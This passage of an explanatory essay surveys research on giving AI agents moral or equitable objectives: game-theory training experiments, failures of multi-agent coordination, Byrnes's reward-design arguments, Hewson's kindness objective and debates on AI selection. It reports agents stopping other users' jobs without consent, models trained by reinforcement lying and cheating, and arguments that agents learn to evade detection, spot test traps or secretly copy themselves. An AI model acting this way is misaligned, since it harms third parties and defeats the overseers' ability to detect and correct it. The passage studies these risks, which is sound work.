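A fifth reward is based on a norm. The agent loses 5 points if it defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and gets 0 otherwise.

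Each of these five rewards fits on one line, including the equality reward, the only one that measures how the points are distributed. The equality reward can be this short mainly because the game has two players whose payoffs are already in the same points. Even so, like the one in the ultimatum game, it does not favour the outcome that is better for both players.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, then used some of these rewards to train a language model, the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. This is the most direct comparison available between selfish and moral objectives, because only the reward changed while the model, game and prompt stayed the same. The comparison did not include the equality reward, so it covers maximising the total payoff and following a norm, but not distributing payoffs fairly.

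The payoffs were slightly different this time. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 4 and the other player got nothing. The prompt used the labels "action1" and "action2" for the moves, so that the model could not just reproduce what its training data said about the prisoner's dilemma. It also included an instruction to choose the move that would earn the highest score, even when the reward was a moral one. In the main experiments, the opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move.

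- Trained on its own points, the model learned to defect.
- Trained on the total, it learned to cooperate.
- Trained on the norm, with a penalty of 3, it almost never defected against an opponent who had just cooperated. It also tended to cooperate with defectors, which the norm did not require.
- Trained on its own points minus the norm penalty, it cooperated about half the time but still avoided defecting against cooperators.

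The selfish reward was the easiest to write, but it did not earn the agent the most points. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects soon earns 1 point a round, while one who always cooperates earns 3. The reward counted only the points from the current round, in which defecting always earns one more point than cooperating. Training therefore probably gave too little weight to the opponent's retaliation.

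Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. These models became more cooperative, though during training they did not become as cooperative as models trained only on moral rewards. In later tests, the two kinds of model played similarly.

The norm carried over well to four other games, which had new names for the moves and an opponent that played at random. Models trained on it almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games, and they usually defected against a defector, so they had not just learned to cooperate every time.

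Training on the total payoff carried over less well to other games. The models cooperated in every game, including one where the highest total required defection. In the prisoner's dilemma they were trained on, cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the opponent does, so a model can get a perfect score by always cooperating, without comparing totals. A designer who looked only at the reward would wrongly expect these models to maximise the total in other games too.

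*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training was long and the other games closely resembled the first, so it is hard to tell how far the learned behaviour generalises. One of Tennant and colleagues' own checks supports this concern. When they swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" after training, the model's behaviour changed, because it had attached a fixed meaning to each label.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained GPT-4o with examples instead of rewards. The researchers wrote one utility function for a self-interested player and another for a moral player, calculated the best decisions under each, and trained the model to copy them. Here too, the moral version was about as easy to produce as the selfish one once somebody had chosen a formula.

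In a two-player game with visible points, moral objectives are only slightly harder to write than selfish ones. Outside such games, maximizing the total payoff requires knowing what everyone else received. Following a norm of cooperation requires only remembering what the other player last did, but someone must decide which actions count as cooperating. In a game, those actions are labelled in advance, whereas a supplier and a customer may disagree about whether a late delivery breached their agreement.

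### A separate agent for every user

Millions of people could each have an agent that serves them faithfully, and the agents would then have to share calendars, computers and roads. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested whether a group does as well with a separate agent for each person as with a single coordinator for everyone. They built 77 scenarios in four settings:

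- Between 4 and 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers want their changes merged into a shared program before a deadline, and there is no time to test every change.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a clinic that is fully booked, so each new booking displaces a routine one, which somebody has to rearrange.
- Groups of 4 to 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them has a particular request, such as eating early because of medication.

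The table gives results for two of the five models in the study, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, when the separate agents could send each other messages. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The third shows how often the clinic both saw the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced one.

| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
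|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merging changes | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator met the special request about twice as often as the separate agents. Without messages, the separate agents achieved almost nothing with the computing budget (7% and 2%).

Some loyal agents acted aggressively for their own users. When sharing a computing budget, agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. These runs usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without such interference, presumably because an agent had at least set priorities. This suggests that loyal agents don't fail because each takes too much for its own user.

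Most of the failures that Paliskara and colleagues traced had less to do with greed. As the number of groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often served their own patients badly by booking an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving someone's routine appointment. In the group orders, the person's request was nearly always sent to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before it arrived.

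Different problems needed different remedies, and some of these reversed the gap:

- With the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Groups of four and eight then did better than the coordinator, though the largest groups did not.
- When a lead announced the priority order for merging changes and dropped the last change from the queue, both models reached 97%.
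- At the clinic, three instructions were enough: insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, above both coordinators.
- For group orders, a lead made no difference. The researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked any order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then met the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when the researchers simply tried again.

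The reversals show that separate agents can serve a group well when somebody supplies the missing priorities or procedures. They don't show that separate agents are better than coordinators with equally good guidance, because the coordinators did not get these extra instructions.

Supplying priorities means deciding whose work matters most. In the first two settings, Paliskara and colleagues assigned a value to each piece of work and scored groups by the total. Agents had to infer these values from what the users said about deadlines and consequences. A coordinator may raise the total by giving a low-priority researcher nothing, and that researcher might reasonably prefer an agent of their own. Paliskara and colleagues also measured how evenly the computing budget served its users, and Opus 5 spread the results more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models.

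### Similar agents on the same road

Separate agents can also hinder each other because they reason alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, simulated 50 commuters who choose between two identical roads every day. If *n* of the *N* commuters take a road, their trip takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes.

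Copies of one small GPT model did fairly well when a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, with trips averaging 64 minutes. When the message also warned that other drivers might see it and switch, nearly all the agents avoided the recommended road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. They stayed put for up to 100 rounds, so they were failing their own users as well as the group. Claude and Gemini models also shifted away from the recommended road after the warning but did not settle permanently on the other one.

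Groups of people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' averaged 80. The overall average was shorter than with agents alone, but anyone who delegated the choice to an agent would have travelled almost twice as long as someone who chose for themselves.

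Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found a similar problem with computer servers. In the last round of one test, nine Claude Haiku agents each had a job to finish. One server could process six jobs and the other could process two, so eight jobs could have succeeded. After learning that the larger server was working again, all nine agents chose it, and only six jobs succeeded. If the other eight agents chose the larger server, the ninth agent's job had a two-in-three chance of succeeding there and was certain to succeed on the smaller one.

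Giving each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, spread the requests out and increased the number of completed jobs for two of the models tested. This remedy doesn't require agents to care about others or compare people's interests. An agent in Harvest or Cleanup gains by taking too much, but agents using the roads and servers did worse when they made the same choice as everyone else, so better selfish reasoning could have fixed much of the problem.

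### What people will pay for

Solving these problems would make loyal agents more useful to their users, but it would not make them impartial. If AI systems do what people want, people will probably use them mostly for their own consumption, as they do with their income. In 2019, the median American household devoted about 3% of its spending to charity and voluntary gifts. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, yet they still spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends. Customers also have reason to prefer an AI agent that works for them over one that works for humanity as a whole, just as employers want staff who work for the business.

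If each agent served only its own user, the outcome would not be bad for people who could all afford good agents, but it would be worse for those with no money, such as animals. Many people dislike animal suffering but still eat meat, because giving it up would be a sacrifice. Their agents could obey every law and social norm without changing this, since current laws and norms allow people to eat meat.

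The argument is about demand for equitable objectives, so it would hold even if they were easy to write. It is an alternative explanation for why companies so often build systems that serve one party. Amsterdam's fraud model is a counterexample, although a city is not a typical customer, because Amsterdam wanted a fair system and paid for one.

One reply is that selfish wants run out, but it is unclear whether they do, since growing wealth has not clearly made people more generous so far. If people could spend at most $1 million a year on themselves, someone with an income of $1 billion would have 99.9% left for other purposes, and moral aims might then direct most of the world's wealth.

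Others think selfishness is the smaller danger. Generous people with mistaken moral views could do great harm with powerful AI, and so could governments that stumble into a war none of them wanted. On this view, helping people reason better about morality and strategy matters more than making them less selfish.

People might also choose to restrain themselves. Somebody who wants to get fit might buy an assistant that nags them to exercise, and citizens could similarly support AI systems that limit everyone's selfishness for the sake of their children. Household spending is a poor guide to such choices, because counting voluntary gifts leaves out the taxes people already pay for schools and hospitals that serve strangers.

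## Proposals to write concern for others into the reward function

Even if a developer wanted a system that restrained itself for other people's sake, and had customers who would pay for it, the developer would need a reward function that trains the system to care about others. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that nobody knows how to write one.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher. His argument, published in December 2025, is about powerful agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, as he thinks the human brain does. The argument does not apply directly to language models that learned most of their abilities by predicting text.

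### A few lines of code

A reward function is a tiny part of a program but has a very large effect on what the program learns. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by practising, gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If a programmer swaps the signs, the same program learns to be an expert at losing, for example at Othello. Yet Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning contains only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it.

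Byrnes claims that a powerful agent with the wrong reward would be callously indifferent to whether people live or die, including its own programmers, even if nothing in the reward were hostile. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he points out that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money and computing power. For example, an agent that picks whatever plan leads to an excellent scientific paper could secretly copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could run extra experiments and hire ghostwriters. Other people's welfare would matter to the agent only where it affected the paper. Byrnes admits that this argument isn't airtight, because training rarely finds the best possible strategy.

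### Lying and getting caught lying

The obvious repair is to penalise bad behaviour such as lying, but a program can deduct points only for lies that somebody detects. The same code therefore implements both "negative reward for lying" and "negative reward for getting caught lying", although only the first sounds like a good rule.

Suppose an agent gains 1 point for a lie and loses 10 if the lie is detected. If overseers catch 30% of lies and the agent can't tell which, a lie loses it 2 points on average, so it does best by being honest. An agent that can judge the risk does better by telling only the lies with less than a 10% chance of detection. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers that limit to 1%, but no penalty deters a lie that nobody can discover. In the same way, a penalty for treating some customers unfairly deters an agent only where an auditor could notice.

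Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on a system's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Game scores and reward models trained on human feedback both fit this description. Such a reward reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" every time, but it reinforces "follow the rules" inconsistently, because some violations go unnoticed and are rewarded.

Testers could tempt an agent to misbehave while secretly monitoring it, but Byrnes expects the agent to learn from this how to recognise traps. By analogy, a prisoner punished for several failed escapes still wants to leave, and would walk out if a riot left the gate open. The analogy is a little unfair, since the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, whereas training also shapes what an agent wants. Byrnes therefore also has to assume that the agent has already profited from some undetected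 misbehaviour, which is plausible because no overseer catches everything.

Training may not favour "never lie" just because it is the simpler rule, since learning programs handle exceptions easily. In Pac-Man, for example, they can learn to avoid ghosts except when the ghosts turn blue. Better monitoring, with AI assistants that improve alongside the agent, would help more. Byrnes grants that it could stop small deceptions from growing into large ones, but he expects the assistants to miss something too.

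Selfish objectives have the same flaw whenever someone has to observe the result. An owner who rewards profit in practice rewards recorded profit, which an agent could falsify. A win at chess is safer because the rules settle who won. When the harm falls on outsiders, as it did with the hospital score, owners also have less reason to look for it.

### Manners learned from text

Developers train language models with behaviorist rewards, yet the models are usually polite and often considerate, which seems to count against this argument. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) agrees that the models behave this way and attributes it to imitation, since they learned from human writing and most humans aren't ruthless. He thinks reinforcement learning pushes models towards ruthlessness. It can turn "it's good if the person is happy" into "make as sure as possible that the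 person is happy", a goal that could be achieved by drugging the person.

He also predicts that AI, whether language models or some new kind of system, will have to rely on reinforcement to get far beyond human knowledge, and that the influence of imitation will then fade. A commenter on the post objects that a good enough imitation of people would include their ability to learn and invent, so models could go beyond their training data while keeping roughly human aims.

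The same commenter notes that reinforcement already makes up a growing share of language-model training. If models stay considerate through much more reinforcement, norms learned from text last longer than Byrnes supposes. But if more of the models' ability comes from reinforcement, his argument applies to them more directly. Byrnes says that models trained by reinforcement on tasks with checkable answers have often lied and cheated.

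Another commenter, replying to *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, suggests that training on text gives a model a range of possible behaviours and that reinforcement then selects among them. If so, developers don't have to create concern for others from scratch. They still need a reward that selects it, and one based on visible behaviour may instead select a convincing appearance of concern, as El and Zou's audience votes often did.

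### A reward is not yet a motive

Training adjusts a system in response to rewards, but it doesn't make the reward function the system's aim. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though their brains would reward them for taking it. An agent punished for detected lies might become honest, lie more carefully, or just give short answers. This problem is separate from outer misalignment, because the agent could learn the wrong thing even if the written objective were perfect.

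*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore when training produces an agent that reasons about how to get reward, rather than one with habits that happen to earn it. In this model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Roughly, a habit that helps with one task in a hundred gets reinforced in 1% of training, while working out how each task is scored can be reinforced in all of it. If the tasks are varied enough, reward-seeking can become dominant in the model even if it is very rare at first. Real training may not behave like this.

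So a bad reward might not produce a callous agent, which weakens Byrnes's prediction. But this doesn't help someone trying to write an equitable reward, because even a good one might fail to make the agent care about others.

### Borrowing from human instincts

Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function may exist because people seem to have one. On his account, evolution gave the brain a reward function in which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good, and part of that function at least sometimes leads to compassion and respect for norms. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) traces the sense of justice to the same instincts. He acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain learns by reinforcement in this sense.

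People can also get rewards from thoughts alone, and Byrnes hopes to use this to avoid the problem with lying. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of someone who sees a large spider and then closes their eyes. The fear remains because the brain responds to the belief that the spider is there as well as to the sight of it. Similarly, it hurts to think of a friend suffering far away, so harming someone can feel bad even if nobody will ever blame you for it. To copy this in a machine, programmers would have to base part of the reward on the machine's internal states, so they would need ways to interpret those states.

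*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) proposes copying two human drives into the reward function. "Sympathy Reward" is pleasure at other people's pleasure and displeasure at their suffering. "Approval Reward" is pleasure when others think well of you, which grows into pride in behaving well even when alone. Byrnes would leave out their hostile counterparts, which are enjoyment of an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights.

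The programmers would first find and label the parts of the system that represent human emotions. They would then use detectors for faces and voices to make the system attend to people, and finally link its thoughts about those people to the reward. This replaces a formula with a set of adjustable parts, but somebody still has to adjust them:

- The detectors influence who counts. If they are too narrow, the system ignores some people, and if they are too broad, it spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes leans towards people only, with animals protected as far as people want them to be.
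- The programmers can choose whose approval the system seeks.
- The strength of sympathy matters too. With far too much, the system might put everyone on a heroin drip, and with far too little, sympathy would have no effect. Byrnes doesn't know where the right setting lies.

### Sympathy has favourites

Leaving out spite would not make sympathy fair. According to Byrnes, people feel less sympathy for those who seem unimportant to them. They also avoid the discomfort of sympathy by looking away, deciding that the sufferer is fine, or not really seeing them as a person. Someone too eager to help one person may do it at another's expense. A system with the same drive might look after the two patients in front of it and neglect two thousand who appear only in a spreadsheet.

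Any concern for fairness would therefore have to come mostly from Approval Reward, as a norm held by the people the system admires. The system might learn to take pride in treating people equally if these role models believed in equal treatment, but it might learn to take pride in other behaviour if they owned slaves.

The effect of approval on behaviour may also depend on a balance of power. People who can catch and shame one another have reason to behave, but a vastly more powerful system that wanted admiration could brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes explores this in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, and concludes that some people's pride in their virtues would survive great power, but that this doesn't happen automatically. Human instincts therefore show that a reward can produce decent behaviour in some people among others of similar power, but not that the same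 reward would be enough for a machine.

Byrnes currently prefers a more modest system that enjoys working out the truth and telling people about it, and leaves the decisions to them. Such a system would depend less on having exactly the right idea of a good future than one that acted alone. He expects even this plan to fail, but he likes the alternatives less.

### Kindness as another person's reward

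Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, offers an objective short enough to write down. Hewson worries that human feedback teaches models to appear kind while other motives, such as curiosity or a drive for influence, shape them underneath. The proposed remedy is a motive to maximise the reward of another individual, the target. At each step, the model chooses the action that maximises

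E[*R*(*a* | *s*)],

where *s* is the situation that the target faces after the model has acted, *a* is what the target does next, *R* is the target's own reward function, and E denotes the expected value.

The model can't observe *R*, so Hewson assumes that it is the same as the model's own reward function, and that the target would behave as the model would. In a conversation, training then works as follows:

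1. The model replies to a message.
2. It writes the person's next message on their behalf.
3. The program swaps the names, so that the model is in the person's position.
4. The program scores the exchange with the usual human-feedback reward plus a reward for some inner motive such as curiosity, and trains the model on the result.

The paper does not test this algorithm, and the fourth step looks like a weak measure of anyone's welfare. If a patient asks about a lump, an honest reply might lead the patient to write "I'm frightened", while false reassurance might lead to "Thank you, that's very clear". A feedback model that gives higher scores to cheerful, well-written messages would then reward the false reassurance. The same model also writes the patient's next message, so training could raise the score by making the imaginary patient easier to please. Because the feedback part of the score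 depends only on text, it is behaviorist in Byrnes's sense.

Hewson concedes that the assumption that a model and its user have identical rewards is far from true. For example, a model rewarded for curiosity would predict that a tired user wanted to explore new ideas. Mohamed and colleagues' method has the same weakness.

Hewson's formula does at least reward attention to the other person directly, so it doesn't depend on whether empathy develops by default. Beren Millidge has argued that empathy arises naturally in systems that learn what is rewarding, because another's pain resembles one's own. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, as when someone likes feta but not tofu.

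Knowing someone's reward perfectly would not settle whether a helper should maximise it. Hewson prefers reward to utility as the target because people's motives include autonomy and freedom, which a helper should not overlook. But the formula includes only the reward one step ahead, so maximising it can favour a pleasant answer now over a useful one later. Maximising reward over a longer period could favour changing the person's desires to make them easier to satisfy.

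### Two people with one helper

Hewson acknowledges that the target could also ask the model to be unkind to an unseen third party, and that the formula does not count that party. Suppose a pupil wants help with a cruel joke about a classmate. If the pupil gains 1 and the classmate loses 20, the formula counts only the gain.

Adding the classmate's loss of 20 to the joker's gain of 1 gives −19, which rules out the joke. But if 30 pupils in a group chat each gain 1 from it, the total is +10, which favours making the joke. The designer then has to exclude malicious pleasures or give extra weight to whoever suffers most. Neither rule is part of the idea of maximising another's reward.

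The difficulty can arise without malice. Suppose a care robot has six hours to divide between two residents, and an hour with Ann gives her 3 units of benefit while an hour with Ben gives him 1.

| Objective | Hours for Ann and Ben | Benefit to Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness to Ann | 6 and 0 | 18 and 0 |
| Kindness to Ben | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 |
| Kindness to both, added up | 6 and 0 | 18 and 0 |
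| Nash welfare | 3 and 3 | 9 and 3 |
| Maximin | 1.5 and 4.5 | 4.5 and 4.5 |

Kindness to one target has the same structure as a selfish objective, except that the single payoff it counts is somebody else's. If the robot is kind to whoever is speaking to it, the resident who speaks first could get all six hours. If each resident has a kind robot, the robots compete, like the loyal agents that had to share a computing budget. Extending kindness to both residents requires a welfare function, as any other equitable objective does.

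### Competition that favours the unscrupulous

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection would tend to favour selfish AI systems even if developers learned to write better objectives. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a design at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. AI designs vary and companies copy the successful ones, which is almost enough for natural selection to occur. Some developers may build altruistic systems, but he argues that others will build less altruistic ones and outcompete them.

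One of Hendrycks's examples resembles Byrnes's point about lying. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, while a careless one tells its agent not to get caught. The careless company's agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better. In Hendrycks's example the careless company takes the market, whereas Byrnes argues that training turns the first instruction into the second within a single system.

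A small advantage could be enough for unscrupulous agents to become the majority. If they start as 1% of agents and spread 5% faster than the rest in each round of copying, they will outnumber the rest after 95 rounds. Rounds could be short, because software can be copied and modified much faster than animals can breed.

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. People direct AI development more than anyone directs the evolution of wild animals. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry suggests that animal domestication is a better comparison. Breeders made dogs friendly and obedient, and AI companies likewise select for helpfulness, even in a fierce race. In the example, if customers drop unscrupulous agents, making them spread 5% more slowly than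 the rest, fewer than one agent in 10,000 will be unscrupulous after 95 rounds.

The debate has continued in 2026. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry describes a paper on "Evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that disputes this reassurance. The journal has since published his response and the authors' short reply. Byrnes's argument does not need competition between systems, so the comparison with dogs does not refute it. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry objects to the related idea that almost any goal leads an intelligent system to seek power. He says this idea rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

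How selection shapes AI agents depends on what the people choosing them can see and whom they care about. Customers will drop an agent that cheats them if they find out, but they have less reason to drop one that cheats strangers on their behalf. Similarly, a breeder of guard dogs wants an animal that is gentle with the family and fierce with everyone else. Domestication might therefore prevent AI from turning on its owners without making it fair to anybody else. Hendrycks's proposed remedies include better motives, limits on what agents may do, and institutions that encourage cooperation. A company that adopts an equitable objective alone could lose business to competitors that don't, but it would not have that disadvantage if they had to adopt one too.
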